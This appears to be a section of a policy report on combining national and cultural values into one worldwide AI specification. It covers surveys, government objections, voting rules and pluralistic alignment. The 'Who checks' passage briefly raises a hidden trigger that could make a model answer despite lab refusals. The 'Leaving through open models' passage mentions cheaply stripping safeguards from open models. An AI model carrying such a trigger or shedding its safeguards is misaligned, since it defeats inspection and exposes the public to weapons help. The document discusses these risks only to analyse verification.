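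Questionnaires look less reliable than dilemmas. Didenko and colleagues cite an experiment in which 56 models filled in 29 psychological questionnaires. Unlike people, models that agreed with a statement tended to agree with its opposite too. In another experiment, the typical correlation between a model's questionnaire answers and its responses to described situations was 0.04, which is close to zero.

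### Differences within a country

People are more consistent than models, but abstract surveys also predict their judgements poorly. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) recruited more than 700 participants in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore for the Re3Culture dataset. Participants filled in two value questionnaires, then chose realistic questions about subjects such as family or work, ranked the values that mattered to each decision, and wrote an answer.

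The researchers could use a person's questionnaire answers to predict which of two values that person would rank higher in a concrete situation only 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A language model had to translate participants' own labels into the questionnaire's categories, and its errors may have lowered the figure. But people's priorities also changed with the subject. Participants gave conformity more weight than self-direction on law and social justice (0.20 to 0.15) and much less on personal life choices (0.12 to 0.36). A developer who used a survey average to set a national model's balance between the two values would get one of these subjects wrong.

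Values also vary widely within countries. On a value survey, the average difference between groups within a country, such as younger and older people or different regions, was 0.306, compared with 0.354 between countries. Chance variation in small groups inflates the first figure, but random samples of participants still matched their country better than these groups did. The four countries are fairly close culturally, and adding Sweden or Nigeria would probably widen the gap between countries. Even so, a model that accurately represented the average Korean would be a poor match for many Koreans.

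Yao and colleagues then had models role-play participants. Telling a model which country and group to represent helped, but even models developed for the region matched the full sample less well than a random group of local people did. The models underestimated how much people within a country differ, and they resembled adults under 45 more than older ones. In Singapore, they matched Chinese, Malay and Indian residents better than smaller groups such as Eurasians. In nearly every country, their answers were closer to what participants thought their society believed than to what participants themselves believed. A model could therefore seem authentically Japanese by repeating what Japanese people assume about one another.

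Training on survey data can make this flattening worse. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) reports that, among models fine-tuned on World Values Survey answers, those that matched a country's answers more closely lost some of the diversity among its people. A ministry that judged its model by the national average would see the improvement but miss this loss.

Hiring local annotators, the usual alternative, may also teach a model less about values than sponsors expect. Yao and colleagues examined a collection of conversations about values and controversial subjects, in which people had chosen between answers and explained why. Only 11 percent of the explanations mentioned agreement with the answer's values, while 56 percent mentioned helpfulness. Korean annotators who choose answers for their helpfulness would mostly teach a model to be helpful, and would teach it little about Korean values.

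People who give the same answer may have different reasons. One participant from Singapore and one from China both said that media companies should be held responsible for spreading misinformation. The Singaporean emphasized accuracy, and the Chinese participant emphasized social harm and public order. A model trained only on their conclusions would not learn this difference, though the two might well disagree about a true report that caused unrest.

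## How governments would receive one aggregated specification

Conitzer and colleagues expect people to accept an aggregated specification more readily if they had a say in it. But governments would decide whether to apply it to chatbots in their countries, and they could object to its author, its content, the procedure that produced it, or the outsiders who enforced it. Deleting a disputed clause would satisfy a government that disliked only that clause, but not one that refuses to let foreigners inspect its models.

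### What each government objects to

A dash marks an objection that has played little part in a government's public complaints so far.

| Government | Author | Content | Procedure | Outside enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Wants every country free to choose its supplier | Political answers, especially about the Chinese state | Wants consensus among states at the UN | Rejects interference in its internal affairs |
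| European Union | Dislikes depending on American clouds | Certain uses of AI, few opinions | Objects when a text bypasses agreed UN processes | Rejects American pressure on its own laws |
| India | Some worry about losing access | An answer about the prime minister, sexualized images | – | – |
| Gulf states | – | Religion, sexual morality, some politics | – | Accept American conditions on chips |
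| South Korea | Wants Koreans to do all the training | – | – | Fears foreign export controls |
| Taiwan | Distrusts Chinese developers | Claims that Taiwan belongs to China | Has no vote at the UN | – |
| Singapore | – | Neglect of regional languages | Wants an inclusive process | Open to a UN convention |
| United States | Rejects texts from UN bodies and limits set by military suppliers | "Woke" answers | Called the choice of UN experts opaque | Rejects it in principle |

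Aggregation would help most with objections to who wrote the specification, since no single company or country would have written it. It would not conflict with South Korea's rule, which concerns who trains a model, so a Korean team could train one from scratch and still follow a worldwide specification. Taiwan would have more to fear, because China has about 60 times as many people, and weighting views by population could bring back the answers Taiwan built its own model to avoid. Counting by UN member state would leave Taiwan out.

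Objections to content are usually narrow. India complained about particular answers and images, the Gulf developers worked mainly on religion and private life, and nobody in these disputes demanded a chatbot that would help make a nerve agent.

Developing countries have pressed hardest on procedure. When the General Assembly set up its AI panel in August 2025, Iraq, speaking for China and the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, demanded their "full inclusion" in shaping AI governance and stressed sovereignty and equity, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. China has since asked for a global framework "at an early date", as long as it rests on consensus. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, also told the Security Council that every country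 should choose AI products according to its own needs. These positions are compatible because a consensus rule would let China block any clause it disliked.

The United States has objected on all four grounds, so a better text would probably not win it over. Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, argued that AI governance serves particular people and so "must be local". An American diplomat told the General Assembly the same month that her government would not give authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian states might influence, according to the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk. The AI Action Plan criticizes codes of conduct that "promote cultural agendas that do not align with American values", as quoted in Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). But in the same article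 Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, describes a discussion about working with other countries on cyberattacks, threats to infrastructure and deepfakes, though the administration had not reached a decision.

### Three readings of sovereign AI

Observers explain the demand for sovereign AI in three main ways, and each explanation predicts a different reaction to a worldwide text.

#### Cultural self-determination

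People now ask chatbots questions they used to ask parents, teachers or clergy. Whoever shapes the answers gains influence over how a society raises its children, though perhaps nobody in that society chose them. Even-handed answers from a foreign company don't solve this for a society that regards a moral question as settled. Almost every state sets its own school curriculum without being called isolationist. By this argument, a state has at least as good a claim to influence a chatbot that teaches its children every day.

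Qatar's Fanar fits this reading best, because its developers changed specific answers about religion and private life. Switzerland's charter and Singapore's work on neglected languages fit it too. The argument is weaker when a government claims to speak for a single national culture, since values vary widely within countries. A state with this motive would have no reason to refuse a rule about weapons, but it would want its own version of any clause on family, sex or faith.

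#### Industrial and supply security

The case for secure supply doesn't depend on values. A domestic model keeps hospitals and ministries running if a foreign supplier cuts them off. It also makes the threat of a cutoff less useful to the supplier, which is why the workshop memo from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance describes sovereignty as a possible deterrent. The memo lists other sources of leverage, such as critical minerals, cheap energy, valuable data and a large market. But a country may be able to use these only once, because suppliers would then look elsewhere.

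South Korea is the clearest case because it removed a team over an image component that had no obvious bearing on values. India moved toward a similar argument after the American limits on Anthropic's models. France is another example. According to CSET, President Emmanuel Macron asked in November 2025 for sovereignty criteria in the EU's choice of large AI computing sites and complained that Europe had "a non-European preference de facto".

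The United States promotes a definition of AI sovereignty that suits it as a seller of AI. Kratsios told the New Delhi summit that real AI sovereignty means "owning and using best-in-class technology". Four months later, Helberg offered "innovation sovereignty" as a better path than building every layer of AI technology at home, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026).

A government worried about supply would care less about a specification's clauses than about who could use it as a reason to cut off access. It might even accept a bargain like the one the Stanford memo considers, in which the United States guarantees access to its best models in return for safety commitments. The memo finds this most workable for countries that have something the United States wants, such as India's data or Brazil's energy, and warns that many governments don't trust American assurances.

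#### Government control of speech

This reading gives more weight to what governments restrict than to the reasons they offer. A state that licenses newspapers and blocks websites is unlikely to ignore a service that privately answers any question from hundreds of millions of people. If the state cares mainly about criticism and protest, its rules for that service are likely to be strictest on those topics.

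China fits well. Its regulators approve public chatbots before release, and Chinese models refuse requests to organize people far more often when they are set in China than when they are set abroad. Yet in Luther and Brown's tests, DeepSeek's general values were closer to American values than to Chinese ones, which a government mainly concerned with protecting Chinese culture would presumably have wanted to change. India's complaint about Gemini fits in part, since it was about the prime minister and came shortly before an election. The Emirati hope for a chatbot that follows the monarchy's line also fits in part, if the report is right.

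A government with this motive would reject any promise that the AI will answer truthfully about the government's conduct, and any foreign audit of the AI's political answers. It could still accept a ban on AI help with weapons, since that would not benefit its critics.

CSET's classification has no category for speech control. It lists China's main motive as national interest, which covers security and economic growth, and places India in all three of its categories. Governments also have good reason to describe speech control as culture, because more people respect culture as a motive. The answers a government changes are more informative. A focus on answers about marriage and prayer suggests a cultural motive, while a focus on answers about officials and demonstrations suggests speech control. A government that cares only about supply would leave the answers alone.

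### Whether governments speak for their publics

Surveys show some public desire for national control, as we would expect if governments refused a worldwide text on behalf of their people. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) asked adults in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. A median of 53 percent trusted the European Union, 37 percent the United States and 27 percent China. *AI anxiety* (Combs, 2025) reports that people tended to trust their own country most.

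Much of this trust seems to depend on who makes the rules. In Turkey, 57 percent of people with a favourable view of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12 percent of those with an unfavourable view. In Poland, 61 percent of people with a favourable view of the EU trusted it to do so, compared with 17 percent of those with an unfavourable view. Few respondents are likely to have compared American and European AI laws before answering. A worldwide specification might therefore be judged on its most visible sponsor, whatever it contains.

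Distrust of the United States does not seem to drive every sovereign AI programme. India, South Korea and Indonesia all have national model projects, yet at least six in ten Indians and at least half of South Koreans and Indonesians trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. This fits better with worries about supply than with popular resentment of American values.

In the United States, the public and the government seem to disagree about international oversight. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) gave American respondents six options for overseeing AI, including their own government, a private company and no oversight. Respondents preferred multinational and public-private partnerships, even though they had rated American dominance in AI as very important. Americans' trust in their own government to regulate AI is also low. Pew found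 that 44 percent trusted it to do so effectively. Stanford's AI Index, as reported by the Ukrainian site dev.ua, put the figure at 31 percent, the lowest of any country it covers, against an average of 54 percent. The gap between the two American figures shows how much such results depend on the survey.

Support for AI rules spans several regions. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, surveyed 6,961 people in Brazil, Denmark, Japan, the Netherlands, South Africa and the United States in April 2025 and concluded that respondents did not want AI regulation weakened. Rivalry between states still affects whom people trust. Li (2026) found in *Public Trust in Global AI Governance* that people who support international cooperation and think AI benefits society have more trust in a wide range of actors, including rivals.

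None of these surveys asked who should decide what a chatbot tells people about religion or politics. Someone could trust the EU to fine a careless company and still not want it to decide how a chatbot answers questions about God. Pew's 25-country survey also didn't include China or any Gulf state, so it provides no evidence about public opinion in countries whose governments make some of the strongest claims to control over content.

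### Five states and three clauses

An invented example shows how much the counting rule matters. Five states, with 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5 percent of the population, consider three clauses. Clause A forbids help with mass-casualty weapons, clause B requires truthful answers about any government, and clause C requires neutral discussion of same-sex relationships.

| State | Share of population | A | B | C |
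|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | accepts | rejects | accepts |
| 2 | 30 | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| 3 | 15 | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| 4 | 10 | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| 5 | 5 | accepts | accepts | accepts |

If each government's vote counts in proportion to its population, a clause passes when

$$\sum_{i=1}^{5} p_i a_i > 50$$

where $p_i$ is the state's percentage of the population and $a_i$ is 1 if it accepts the clause and 0 if it rejects it. Clause B gets 15 + 10 + 5 = 30 and fails. Clause C gets 40 + 15 + 5 = 60 and passes. With one vote per state, both pass by 3 to 2. Under unanimity, only clause A survives.

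| Rule | Clauses adopted | States that lose at least one vote | States bound by a clause they rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes weighted by population | A, C | 2, 3, 4, 5 (60 percent of people) | 2, 4 (40 percent) |
| One state, one vote | A, B, C | 1, 2, 4 (80 percent) | 1, 2, 4 (80 percent) |
| Unanimity | A | 1, 3, 4, 5 (70 percent) | None |

Each aggregation rule favors at least one state. Weighting votes by population gives State 1, the largest, everything it wants, and requiring unanimity does the same for State 2, which accepts the fewest clauses. The last column matters more for acceptance because losing a vote can affect states differently. State 3 can still require truthful answers at home if clause B fails, but State 2 has to accept a chatbot that breaks State 2's rules if clause C passes.

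Voting on clauses separately can also produce a text that most states would refuse. Under one state, one vote, all three clauses pass, but only States 3 and 5 accept all three, so the complete document would fail 3 to 2 if put to a vote as a whole.

The example so far treats each government as the voice of everyone in its state. Suppose instead that 80 percent of people support clause B in the states that accept it, and 40 percent do in the states that reject it. Counting individuals gives

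$$0.8 \times 30 + 0.4 \times 70 = 52$$

and clause B passes. A specification that surveyed people directly could then require truthful answers about governments in States 1 and 2, where both the government and most of the people oppose the requirement. Those governments would have a fair complaint. So would the 40 percent of their citizens who wanted clause B, if only governments voted.

#### A real vote at the UN

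Each state has one vote in the UN's committees. In late November 2026, the Second Committee, which handles economic matters, voted 79 to 57 to approve a Russian draft supporting the UN's scientific panel and dialogue on AI. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives 47 abstentions, while the Russian newspaper Kommersant gives 42. China, India, Brazil and Qatar voted in favour, according to the Russian news site Nakanune. The 79 supporters were 41 percent of the UN's members, but they included the two most populous countries, so weighting votes by population would probably have given the draft a larger margin.

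The draft's content was mild, affirming the UN's role in discussing non-military AI and calling for respect for human rights. Most of the objections EconoTimes reports concerned procedure. The European Union thought the text departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process before talks on it had properly begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural, and the United States complained that the draft favoured particular technologies. Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no secure funding to take part in the next dialogue. The sponsors, who also included Belarus and North Korea, probably made Western governments less receptive. The draft was due to go to the full Assembly in December.

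### Voting rules that disagree

Changing the formula would not remove these disputes. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options. The voters could be delegates ranking drafts X, Y and Z of the same clause.

| Number of delegates | 4 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | X | X | Y | Z | Z |
| Second choice | Y | Z | Z | X | Y |
| Third choice | Z | Y | X | Y | X |

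Under the Borda count, a draft earns two points for each first place and one for each second place. Draft Z wins with 25 points, against 24 for Y and 20 for X. Instant runoff removes the draft with the fewest first places, Z, and transfers its votes to those voters' second choices, so X beats Y by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs compares the drafts two at a time. X beats Y by 12 to 11, Y beats Z by 13 to 10, and Z beats X by 15 to 8, so the results form a cycle. Dropping the narrowest result, X over Y, leaves Y as the winner. The same rankings therefore produce a different winner under each of three respectable rules, and a government whose preferred draft lost could point to a rule under which it would have won.

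The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule escapes such problems entirely. He wanted a rule that could handle any set of individual rankings, produce a consistent collective ranking, and respect unanimous preferences. He also wanted the order of any two options to depend only on how people ranked those two. With three or more options, only a dictatorship meets all these conditions. Designers therefore must drop at least one condition, usually the last, and each choice favours different voters.

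Governments could also vote dishonestly. Suppose three of them rate a proposed answer from 0 to 10, and their honest ratings are 3, 6 and 6, which average 5. If the first government reports 0 instead of 3, the average drops to 4, closer to its honest rating, but the median stays at 6. Conitzer and colleagues note that the median is safe in this setting but that every reasonable voting rule sometimes rewards misreporting. States are well placed to exploit this because they can instruct their delegations and, in some countries, organize what citizens tell a survey.

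The usual way of training chatbots already contains a voting rule. Halpern and colleagues show that, under ideal conditions, a reward model fitted to people's choices ranks answers by their Borda scores. An answer's Borda score here is the chance that a random person prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. This ranking favours answers that many people find tolerable over answers that some love and others hate. On same-sex relationships, a model trained on the whole world's choices would probably give a bland answer that was of little use to a worried teenager, but many governments might prefer it to a clear answer they disagreed with.

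The Borda method also lets paraphrases of one answer change how other answers score, even when nobody's opinion has changed. A state allowed to submit candidate answers could exploit this by sending in fifty versions of its own, so the rules would have to cover who supplies the options as well as who votes on them.

### Models that hold several views

A single specification can allow more than one answer. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways a single model could reflect disagreement.

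An Overton-pluralistic model, named after the range of opinions a public considers acceptable, presents every reasonable answer to a question. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if some evidence supports it or large parts of the population agree with it. In the example above, State 2 could object that the model presents acceptance of same-sex relationships as reasonable, and people in State 5 could object that it presents condemnation as reasonable. Which answers the model presents also depends on whose opinions set the range. A worldwide survey would include both views, while a survey in one strict country might include only one.

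A steerable model takes on a particular perspective when asked. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), researchers often use steering to fit models to particular cultures, which makes steering the closest technical match to a national version. Sorensen and colleagues warn that someone must decide which perspectives to allow and that broad labels can reduce a people to a stereotype. For governments, the main issue is who does the steering. A gay user in State 2 might choose a perspective that the state forbids. If only the government can choose, the model offers citizens no more pluralism than a national model would.

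A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as the population would. If 60 percent of people favoured neutral discussion of same-sex relationships, the model would discuss them neutrally in about six conversations out of ten. Sorensen and colleagues see this as useful for simulating opinion surveys. A public chatbot that followed this rule would, by chance, treat people who asked the same question differently.

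These designs will appeal mostly to governments that already value pluralism. China's national standard requires a chatbot to answer questions about the political system without including any of 31 listed risks, and a balanced survey of views on the Communist Party would probably include several of them.

Conitzer and colleagues also consider building many AI systems instead of one, which they compare to friends going to different restaurants when they can't agree. Each country could build a system from its own citizens' feedback, or designers could collect everyone's feedback and then group people by their views. The second method could put a liberal in Riyadh and a liberal in Berlin in the same group, which many governments would like even less than a single worldwide specification. Separate systems can also divide people unnecessarily and may come into conflict when they interact.

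### A small binding core with local layers

A compromise would make a few clauses binding everywhere and leave the rest to each country. In the example, clause A would bind every state. States 3, 4 and 5 would add clause B, and States 1, 3 and 5 would add clause C. Every government would get exactly the clauses it accepts, but 70 percent of the population would have no guarantee of truthful answers about governments. OpenAI's red lines and localized versions have a similar structure, although a company decided which rules apply everywhere.

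The American philosopher John Rawls provided the best-known justification for this kind of agreement in *Political Liberalism* (1993). He thought people with incompatible religious and moral beliefs could reach an "overlapping consensus", in which they support the same political principles for reasons drawn from their own beliefs. A Catholic, a Confucian and an atheist can all oppose nerve agents without agreeing on why killing is wrong. Rawls contrasted this with a truce, which lasts only while neither side is strong enough to break it. He was writing about citizens of a democracy, so the idea applies less clearly to states that jail their critics, but a ban on help with weapons requires much less agreement than a theory of justice does.

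A core rule against mass-casualty weapons could survive a change in the balance of power if governments sincerely reject such weapons. If Washington and Beijing accept the rule only because each fears the other's models, either might drop it after gaining a clear lead. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) reports that the two governments disagree about the role of the UN and about the values that AI rules should reflect. They still reached their 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons, which did not require them to settle either dispute.

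#### The scope of the core

Even a short rule leaves room for dispute. Drafters would have to decide whether a cyberattack on a hospital network counts as a mass-casualty weapon, and how much chemistry a student may learn from a chatbot. Some governments would try to add their own priorities. China's standard, for example, groups separatism and subversion with terrorism as risks. Human rights advocates would want a ban on helping with persecution, which OpenAI's red lines already include, but some governments would refuse it.

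States with weapons of their own would also want exemptions. In autumn 2025 a UN committee voted 118 to 9 for a resolution on the risks of putting AI into nuclear command systems. According to Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, the opponents included the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea, all of which have nuclear weapons. These states might well accept clause A for public chatbots while insisting that it doesn't cover their own weapons laboratories. The clause would still protect against terrorists, which is probably its most useful function.

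#### Who checks

More than 20 leaders, including Ireland's prime minister, Micheál Martin, backed a Norwegian and Finnish proposal in September 2026 for independent safety tests before companies release advanced models. The proposal also asks UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when a model crosses a danger threshold, according to The Irish Times. Days earlier, Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States would oppose any "globalist scheme of control".

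Suspicion aside, an inspector who sees only a model's answers may misjudge the rules behind them. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) measured how well models followed different organizations' decision processes and found that, in one field, models with widely different scores were about equally accurate in their final decisions. An inspector checking local layers for hidden political instructions could face the same problem. Clause A should be easier to check, because a tester can ask for help with a weapon and see whether the model refuses. But good test questions require weapons knowledge that governments don't want to share, and a refusal in the laboratory doesn't rule out some trigger that would make the model answer.

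#### Leaving through open models

Anyone who has downloaded an open model can remove its safeguards cheaply, and inspectors of public services would not notice. Governments could therefore evade the core without formally leaving it by signing the text, applying it to licensed chatbots, and letting a ministry run an altered copy. The United States advertises open models as a route to sovereignty. Kratsios told foreign governments in New Delhi that American open models allow local training and cultural adaptation "without embedded political orthodoxies". A government that can adapt a model this way can also remove its safety rules.

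The core would therefore have to bind developers before they publish a model. This is fairly practical because few organizations can train the most capable models, and the United States and China hold about 90 percent of the world's AI computing power, according to CSET. If both countries enforced a rule on their own companies, it would cover most of the danger, whether or not other governments agreed. But it would give those governments a new reason to object to the specification's author, since two powers would have decided for everyone. It also would not affect capable models already in circulation.

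### Whether building a model means refusing a rule

The number of national models does not show that governments would reject every common text. Singapore funds SEA-LION, and in September 2026 its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly that states should consider a UN framework convention on AI safeguards and perhaps an international institution to set technical standards. Switzerland's charter for Apertus rules out power-seeking by the model. China, which has the strictest national rules on chatbot answers, warns about weapons and loss of control in its safety framework.

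Refusals don't correlate with model-building either. The country that objects most strongly to global governance is the United States, which needs a sovereign AI programme less than any other country. Its position also changed with its government. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* notes that the Biden administration led a UN resolution on AI in 2024, and that the Trump administration sees governance by an international body as an obstacle to innovation. Trump gave a blunter reason after meeting Xi in September, according to The Irish Times: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." France has a stake in Mistral, but its nuclear arsenal is the likelier reason it voted against the resolution on nuclear command. Norway backed international testing in September and voted against the Russian draft in November, so a government that wants strong rules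 can still vote against a text on AI governance.

However, this evidence shows only that having a national model is weak grounds for expecting a government to refuse, not that governments would accept a narrow safety rule. Ireland can support mandatory tests at little expense because it has no frontier developer, and American and Chinese companies would pay for them. The Stanford memo also found that debates about sovereignty seldom deal with catastrophic risks, which many governments consider remote, so a lack of objections to a rule on biological weapons doesn't mean that governments agree to it.

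Building a national model could also make a government less willing to accept such a rule later. A state without a developer loses nothing when an international body can delay a release, but South Korea, which has a new programme for frontier models, could lose a great deal if foreign testers held one back while an American rival was already on sale. It would then object because of lost sales and fear of unequal treatment. To meet this objection, the testing body would have to apply the same thresholds and deadlines to every developer, including those in the United States and China.
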